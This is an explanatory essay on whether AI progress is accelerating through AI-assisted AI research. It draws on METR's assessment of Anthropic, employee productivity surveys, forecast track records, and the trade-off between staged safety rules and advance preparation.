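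Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow change could hold for hospitals and banks but not for AI laboratories, which produce the next models. If AI greatly speeds up the laboratories' research, capability could rise quickly while the rest of the economy is still learning to use the previous generation of models.

### What adoption shows about capability

Adoption figures combine the decisions of millions of people who have different needs and hear about new tools at different times. This smooths the total, so the Census Bureau's graph would look much the same whether models had improved slowly or all at once. The gradual rise in adoption is therefore very weak evidence that capability rose gradually. Rising use is also weak evidence that models are improving, since it can come from lower prices, users gaining practice or pressure from employers.

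Continued spending is better evidence that an ability is useful than a single purchase, because a firm may buy AI once out of curiosity but is less likely to keep increasing its budget for something that doesn't work. Even so, spending gives only a rough minimum for how useful the ability is, since it doesn't include what a model could do for customers who haven't tried it or aren't allowed to use it.

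A better way to detect a change in capability is to watch the people with the fewest obstacles to using AI, over weeks instead of years. If use rises sharply among programmers just after a release, while prices and rules stay the same, the new model is probably the reason. If researchers at AI companies tried a new model and went back to the old one, that would be a much better sign of a plateau than a flat year in the Census figures.

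## Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies employ few people, but their use of AI could affect the overall pace of AI progress because they build the next models. If each model speeds up the research that leads to its successor, steady progress could accelerate rapidly. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that many years of progress at the current rate would then take only months. Whether that happens depends on how quickly research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out.

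### When feedback accelerates progress

Software efficiency is the amount of useful AI work that a fixed amount of computing can do. It rises when researchers find better designs and training methods. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) yields *r* doublings of efficiency:

*software efficiency = constant × (cumulative research effort)^r*

Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research goes twice as fast. But the next doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last one did, by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Therefore

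*time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2*

If *r* is 1, the two effects cancel and efficiency doubles at a constant rate. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 months | 8 months | 20 months | 7 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 months | 3.8 months | 2.1 months |
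| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 1.5 months | 8 days |

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below, much as Yudkowsky's reactor depended on *k*. The cases are hard to tell apart early on, because with an *r* of 1.2 the second doubling arrives only three weeks sooner than with an *r* of 1. A burst of progress after full automation wouldn't show that *r* is above 1 either, because a sudden supply of AI researchers would speed up progress at first even if *r* were well below 1.

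To estimate *r*, researchers compare how many times efficiency and cumulative effort doubled over the same period. If efficiency doubled ten times and effort eight times, *r* is 1.25. If effort instead doubled eleven times, *r* is 0.91, which is below 1, and the conclusion reverses. Errors of that size are easy to make because effort could mean the number of researchers, their pay or the computing they use. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. If every value in that range is equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the chance that *r* is above 1 is about 58%. The value of *r* could also fall as software approaches its physical limits. Researchers were still working on the question in July 2026, when Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham wrote for METR about a new model of whether the feedback could sustain itself.

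### Limits from computing and human work

AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, uses a rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

*research speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in computing)^0.45*

If computing power stays the same, researchers must become 3.5 times as productive to double the pace of research. Making them ten times as productive would make research only 3.5 times as fast.

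This rule also raises the value of *r* needed for feedback to accelerate progress. With a fixed number of chips, doubling efficiency would speed up research by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.5, instead of 2, so *r* would have to be above 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8. The true threshold may be lower, because better software also reduces the computing that many experiments need, and some estimates of *r* may already account for scarce computing.

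In practice the number of chips is growing. Kwa says computing is tripling every year, which by the same rule multiplies total research input by about 1.6 a year even if AI gives researchers no help. This growth could sustain fast progress for as long as companies can pay for the chips, but most of it comes from ordinary investment rather than feedback.

The other limit is the work AI can't do, which is a bottleneck in research as in other jobs. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. But Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions could come soon.

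### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

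METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Question | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| How fast have Anthropic's scores risen since October 2025, compared with before? | 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| How much does this depend on the method of analysis? | From 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| What if the data include all developers? | 1.4 times |
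| How fast is Anthropic improving its models overall, compared with March 2024 to October 2025? | About twice as fast; 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising |
| How much of the current acceleration is due to AI? | Perhaps 80% |

The overall estimate applies only to well-specified tasks. It is a judgement that also draws on evidence other than the index, most of which is secret. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its broad conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted the evidence for them.

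Outsiders therefore have to trust METR more than they normally would. METR received no compensation from Anthropic other than free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Even with the secret evidence, METR remained considerably uncertain, because much of the material had several plausible interpretations.

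The lower figure for all developers seriously complicates this evidence. METR suggests that Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Anthropic may also have been catching up. In November 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro held the record on the public index, and a year later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did. A company that moves from behind into the lead must improve faster than the frontier for a while, even if the frontier advances at a constant pace.

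### Anthropic's own estimate

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the same question. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code it merged into its products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company judged that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its pace. It also had a more powerful internal model, "Model 2", which it did not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026).

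The private version of the report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

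These estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be scientifically meaningful, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic meets the threshold if two conditions hold. First, overall progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the increase must plausibly come from AI automating the research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

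METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models as of 15 July was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the secret evidence, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

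Anthropic has incentives both to overstate and to understate its progress. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like fast progress. But if Anthropic crosses one of its own safety thresholds, it will face harder questions about why it is continuing.

### What employees report

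Employees' own estimates are higher than any of these. In a survey Anthropic ran in March 2026, the median respondent reported producing four times as much with AI. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers a speed-up that large very unlikely. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, the figure would mean AI is as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and when thinking.

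By Greenblatt's rule, making researchers four times as productive would make research as a whole about 2.1 times as fast. But in April, Anthropic said that the effect of AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling, and that AI was helping more with engineering than with research judgement. A fourfold gain in productivity could be consistent with this only if computing power limited research even more than the rule implies. More likely, employees overestimated their gains, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

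METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found other problems with its staff survey. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk because of the small sample, the coarse answer options and the way Anthropic framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR agreed that the risk from the models of that time was very low, but mainly because of other evidence. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

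### Why more code is not the same as more research

Code output can be measured without relying on anyone's memory or opinion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code Anthropic merges. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

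Kwa tried to work out how large the real gain might be. In the simplest version, researchers used to spend half their time on code and half on everything else, and AI helps only with the code:

*research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5*

A researcher who writes eight times as much code is then 8^0.5, or about 2.8, times as productive. This figure hardly depends on whether code can replace other kinds of work. If it can't, researchers would write eight times as much code only if coding had become more than 20 times as fast, which would free most of their time for other work. If it can, coding would need to be only about five times as fast, because researchers would spend most of their time on it.

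The more serious problem is that counting lines of code may overstate productivity gains. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, although with only ten developers the true figure could be from 1.2 to 2.6. If the same were true at Anthropic, its eightfold increase would shrink to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate of the productivity gain would fall to about twofold. Researchers also use AI to make things they would not have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks and a complete reworking of the statistics for a single check.

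Kwa estimates a productivity gain of about 2.5 times, which implies a research speed-up of about 1.7 times under Greenblatt's rule. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also arrive at 1.7, by taking METR's twofold acceleration and attributing 80% of it to AI. The agreement is encouraging because one estimate is based on lines of code and the other on benchmark scores. But both rely on rough guesses, and Kwa's applies to a period several months earlier.

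### Other possible causes

Even a precise measurement of progress can't show how much of it came from AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Compute was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain a faster pace only if its growth had sped up. METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. People could raise the pace by devising better training methods, and an unusually slow earlier period would make the acceleration look larger than it was.

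Progress can also speed up when AI does little of the research, as it did with the first reasoning models. Attributing all of the 2024 speed-up that Epoch AI found to AI doing research would have been a serious mistake, because models could do far less research then than they can now. METR's 80% figure is a considered guess by people who saw far more evidence than outsiders can, but nobody has tested it experimentally.

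### A change of pace at one company

In the year after October 2025, Anthropic progressed 1.9 times as fast as before, making almost two years' worth of progress at the old rate. This put it about 11 months ahead of its earlier trend, with a 95% interval of 6 to 22 months. Even if a single model had produced this entire lead, it would be far short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

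The acceleration probably came from more than one model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that with only Anthropic's public models, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Claude Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at the same rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that improves AI.) He thinks the internal models rule that out because they continued to pull away from the old trend. Including them also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. This comparison works only if all the models are dated the same way. Dating internal models by when Anthropic trained them and older models by when it released them would make the trend look too steep at the end.

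There is fairly good evidence of a change of pace at Anthropic on tasks with clear answers. The evidence for the whole field is weaker, because public records have stayed fairly close to Epoch AI's straight trend line since September 2024. But these records may lag, because companies use their strongest models internally before releasing them, if they release them at all.

A change of pace also doesn't show that the feedback is getting stronger. AI could have doubled the speed of research once, by taking over most of the coding, and it may have little more to add until it can also choose good experiments. In that case, Anthropic would again make as much progress in the year to October 2027 as it used to make in two years. If it made three or four years' worth while its computing and staff grew no faster than before, that would be strong evidence that the feedback was strengthening. METR found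 no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but the details of that analysis are redacted.

Benchmark scores may not settle the question. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and Kinniment and colleagues have the same problem with METR's own tests of the abilities that matter for AI research. The units of any index are also somewhat arbitrary. A better measure would be the computing needed to train a model to a fixed standard. If that amount halved in twelve months, then in eight, then in five, software progress would be accelerating on any reasonable scale.

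A company could find out how much of the acceleration came from AI by randomly assigning some of its research teams to work with last year's model for a few months. The difference in progress between these teams and the others would be a direct estimate of what the newer model contributes. If the company repeated the experiment with each new generation and the difference kept growing, AI's contribution to research would be growing too.

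## What each view implies for forecasts, and how forecasts have fared

Two forecasters can agree about what today's models can do and still predict dates years apart for the same milestone, because they expect progress to follow different curves. Time horizons are the simplest example, since a forecaster only has to count doublings.

### From a curve to a date

Suppose the best model has a 50% time horizon of 16 hours, and someone wants to know when models will reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. The number of doublings is

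*log₂(167 ÷ 16) ≈ 3.4*

This takes about 24 months at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, and about 14 months at a rate of one every four months. Starting from January 2027, a forecaster using the slower rate would predict January 2029 and one using the faster rate would predict March 2028, even though they agree about every existing model.

The next table adds a curve that accelerates, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

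| Target | Doublings needed | Every 7 months | Every 4 months | 4 months at first, then 10% shorter each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 24 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 49 months | 28 months | 21 months |
| Forty working years (80,000 hours) | 12.3 | 86 months | 49 months | 29 months |

With the acceleration, the first target arrives about two months earlier and the last 20 months earlier. Slight acceleration therefore has little effect on a forecast for next year but a large effect on one for 2030.

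Cotra gives a reason to expect horizons to accelerate even if AI doesn't speed up research. Nobody can usefully split a one-hour debugging job among several people, but teams routinely split a month-long project. If most long projects consist of many shorter ones, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any length, with some copies managing others. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

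A jump brings the forecast date forward by the time that progress would otherwise have taken. A jump equal to nine months of progress, like the one that came with the first reasoning models, would shorten the 14-month wait to five. AI Impacts' minimum for a discontinuity is ten years of progress, or 17 doublings at the seven-month rate. A jump of that size would raise the horizon from 16 hours to over two million, or about a thousand working years. Forecasters can't tell from a trend when a jump will come, so those who expect jumps should give a wider range of dates, including some very early ones.

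A forecast can depend as much on the choice of target as on the curve. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds nine to 16 months. The forecast also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* tentatively estimated that by March 2026, publicly available models already had a horizon of at least a month on some programming tasks that are easy to check. METR (2026) warns that many people overstate how precise its measurements are.

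Published forecasts depend on these assumptions too. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved one forecaster's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now assumed that horizons were doubling every four months instead of every 5.5. (The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. A median date is one that the forecaster thinks as likely to be too early as too late.)

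### Four ways to forecast

Extending a trend is the easiest forecasting method to check because anyone can redo the calculation. But the forecaster still has to choose a measure and how much of its history to use. For example, a trend fitted to 2019–2023 would have missed the change of pace that followed.

Some forecasters instead model how AI will speed up AI research. Such a model can predict an acceleration before it appears in any trend, but it depends on quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Small errors in estimating these quantities compound, because each month's progress affects the next.

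Surveys of experts and skilled forecasters can draw on knowledge that is hard to put in a formula. But AI experts have no special training in forecasting, and respondents often answer quickly. A survey's median also doesn't show which curve of progress they had in mind.

A fourth method extrapolates AI companies' revenue. If Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualised revenue of about $105 billion tripled every year, it would reach $1 trillion in about two years and $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of today's world output, in a little over four. Someone who thinks transformative AI must first earn sums like these will therefore expect it around 2030 or later, even with very fast growth. But revenue depends on adoption. If Yudkowsky is right that the decisive system could come before most of the economy has changed, there will be little sign of it in revenue beforehand.

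### The AI Futures Project's November update

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project moved their forecasts for two milestones much earlier. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

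All of them now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected a SAR soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Their main reason was the 1.7-fold speed-up that they had inferred from METR's study of Anthropic. Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then estimated the arrival of a SAR in several ways:

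| Method | Estimated arrival of a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the shares of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
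| Tom Davidson's simple model of feedback in software research | Some time in 2027 |
| The group's full model, using only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The first three methods don't assume that AI will speed up research any further. A forecast of 2027 can therefore come from plain extrapolation, without assuming an intelligence explosion or any discontinuity.

The agreement between the methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them use data from Anthropic, whose employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. The full model is also hard to trust on this point, since it had just given a very low probability to the speed-up it was then adjusted to match. When Lifland and colleagues also required its runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, its forecast dates moved later. They investigated why the model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

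### The case for slower change

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt what people inferred from them. His most important objection concerns the step from a SAR to TED-AI. An AI that is superb at AI research might still need data from medicine, law or manufacturing, and collecting it could take a long time. METR studied only the automation of AI research, so its results can't show how long that step will take.

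He also thinks AI explains less of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing used to train models, but not in the computing used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. Tadepalli calculates that doubling experimental computing relative to its trend would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. If the effects multiply, that would explain only part of a twofold acceleration, leaving a factor of 1.6 unexplained.

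Finally, Tadepalli questions how much AI helps each researcher. In informal polls at Anthropic, reported speed-ups reached 12-fold. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing, to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3-fold, which leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. He thinks the true figure is somewhat higher.

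Others hold positions in between. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that Ramez Naam, a technology writer who predicted that solar power would get cheaper, argued in September that an intelligence explosion is not imminent.

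Someone who expects AI progress to be gradual can still expect major changes soon. Christiano, who made the best-known case for gradual progress, is now among those who expect the most to happen soon. Mowshowitz reports that in November Christiano predicted very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months, and called for a pause.

### How eighteen months of forecasts did

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with events in October 2026. Todd found that the public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months generally took between six and 18 months.

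| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
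| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | 2026 |

The last forecast, from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, was wrong by about 28 years. Todd counted a solution from September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. He had estimated a 7% chance by December 2027. He had thought solving hard problems with known answers might be much easier than having new ideas.

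Todd attributes most of his early errors to a change in the pace of progress. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. On the ECI, that would mean forecasting a rise of 10 points a year, or 15 over 18 months, while the actual trend rose 21. A forecaster can make this kind of error without any sudden jump in progress, by being reasonably unsure which of two trends will continue. Todd also extrapolated percentages by adding points instead of scaling them. He now thinks that after a rise from 2% to 4%, one should expect 10% to become 20%, not 12%.

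His scoring probably exaggerates how much the forecasts underestimated progress, though not by enough to change the conclusion. By October, a forecast for the end of 2026 could already have proved too low, but not yet too high. The misses are also related, since underestimating one trend can make forecasts for mathematics, programming and revenue all too low.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives nearly the opposite impression. Only one of the five forecasts it had settled by August came true. The failures included forecasts that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that it would write 90% of code. But the site picks the most attention-grabbing public predictions, which are likely to be extreme, so Todd's collection is a better guide to what informed people expected.

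### Cotra's forecast and a jump that did not come

Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 failed within weeks. On 14 January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she forecast 24 hours in case progress had sped up. She gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40 hours.

In February, METR roughly estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 already had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and the model solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. By March, Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI would still fail half of 24-hour tasks in December, and she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from February, it would reach a little under 100 hours by the end of the year, about four times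 her first forecast.

Like Todd, she had given an old trend too much weight. She was more cautious about research as a whole. She kept her 10% estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, because AI still seemed worse than people at judgement and creativity. But she wrote that, for the first time, she could see no solid trend that ruled it out.

Forecasters have also expected jumps that did not happen. Greenblatt (2025) writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen fairly good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, as developers greatly expanded reinforcement learning. He thought this might bring an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 fell nearly two doublings short of that, though horizons did grow faster that year than before.

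### The olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano's disagreement produced one clear test. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. In July 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached that standard, scoring 35 out of 42.

Both men had thought gold unlikely, but Yudkowsky gave it twice the probability that Christiano did. An observer who had trusted their views equally should now trust Yudkowsky's at odds of two to one, or 67%, a modest change from 50%.

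The result is also better evidence about how fast AI progressed than about whether progress was gradual or sudden. Google DeepMind's systems had scored 28 in 2024, one point below the gold-medal threshold, so the last step to gold was small. Christiano expected smooth progress and was wrong about how fast it would be in mathematics. Forecasts of how far scores would rise in a single year would have tested their disagreement better.

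### How *AI 2027* has compared with events

When the AI 2027 scenario was published, it was already faster than its team's median forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by a team member, says that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had by then moved to 2028 and that other members expected it later. It suggests reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the futures the team thought possible. Events that run somewhat behind the scenario would therefore roughly match the team's expectations.

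In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress was running at about 65% of the pace implied by the scenario's quantitative predictions. They raised this to about 75% in July. The result depends on how one combines the predictions. Averaging over categories gave 58–66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75%.

The results behind this average varied widely. In the scenario, scores on a standard programming benchmark rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, but its value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. According to Todd, the scenario put the largest AI company's annualised revenue at $38 billion for September 2026, and Anthropic had about $65 billion.

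At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's transition from automated programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing and staff to slow, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's speedup of research, one of the measures that had lagged in February, was five months ahead of the scenario. The reversal rests largely on METR's study of one company, so it is at least as strong evidence that these forecasts are unstable as that the scenario was right.

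The scenario's early accuracy is also only weak evidence for its ending. Until 2027, it describes continued growth in benchmark scores, revenue and computing power, which people with quite different views of AI self-improvement could also have expected. A stronger test is whether automated research then speeds up progress as much as the scenario describes.

### Errors about capability and errors about the economy

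Forecasters who greatly underestimated AI progress in mathematics were mostly right about the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on output or employment by late 2026, and there has been none. Some of them may have been right by accident. If they expected a small economic effect because they thought models would be weak, their error about the models was cancelled out by their failure to foresee delays in adoption.

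The opposite mistake is to forecast capability well but assume that economic effects will follow immediately. AI Forecast Ledger's list of failed predictions includes the claims that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that agents would join the workforce in 2025. An accurate forecast of test scores would not have been enough to judge either claim, because both outcomes also depended on hospitals and employers changing how they work. Managers have similarly overestimated how many jobs they would cut.

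Forecasts of AI revenue have been both too low and too high. Superforecasters underestimated the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But OpenAI's revenue was reportedly running $20 billion below earlier projections in October, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), and Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Some sceptics have done worse. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked Zitron's 2024 description of Meta as "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. This growth refutes the prediction of decline, though advertising could have produced it even if Meta's AI models were poor.

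A forecaster should therefore estimate separately when a model will be able to do a job, when it will be reliable enough to be worth using, and when most employers will use it. The MIT projection for 2030, for example, covers only the first two, and only for written tasks.

### Monitoring trends or preparing in advance

If progress is gradual, governments and companies can watch the trends and use staged rules, which require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level. They then don't have to pay for safeguards against abilities that may be decades away, and they can improve the rules as they learn more.

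The stages have to come early enough, though. Suppose a set of safeguards takes 12 months to put in place and an ability doubles every four months. The ability will double three times in those 12 months, so work on the safeguards must begin when models are at an eighth of the dangerous level. With a doubling time of seven months, it could begin at about 30% of that level. If a regulator chose 30% and the doubling time then fell to four months, the safeguards would arrive about five months late, even without a sudden jump in ability.

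People must also notice when a model has reached the next stage. Anthropic did not declare that its models of 15 July had crossed its early-warning threshold. On 5 November, nearly four months later, METR published its view that they plausibly had. An ability that doubles every four months would have almost doubled in that time. The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, which is very hard to measure. A simpler test, such as whether a model can break into a particular network, would leave less room for dispute, but a company could pass it without being dangerous, or fail it and still be dangerous.

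If abilities may jump, preparing before any sign of danger is safer. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, or at least a much slower pace. They argue that companies are not on track to make a SAR share human goals, and that China could probably steal the method for training one. Such measures take time to negotiate, so a warning that arrived with the dangerous system would come too late to put them in place.

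Early preparation does more harm if the danger turns out to be distant, since a long pause delays useful medicines and tools. It can also target the wrong system. Someone who had designed safeguards in 2008 for a program that rewrites its own code would have had to start again for today's language models. If people make large sacrifices to prepare for a jump that doesn't come, they may be less willing to act the next time.

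Mowshowitz argues that a plan should work whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or later. Smith doubts that safety policy should centre on whether an intelligence explosion is near. Both positions support measures that would be useful whether progress is gradual or sudden, such as protecting models from theft and practising how to shut them down.

Preparation can also make staged rules work better. If a company builds and tests its safeguards in advance, so that it can switch them on in four months instead of 12, it can wait to start until models reach half the dangerous level instead of an eighth. A jump of more than one doubling would still take models past the dangerous level before the safeguards were on, so a company that takes jumps seriously would have to switch them on sooner and accept that it may pay for them before it needs them.
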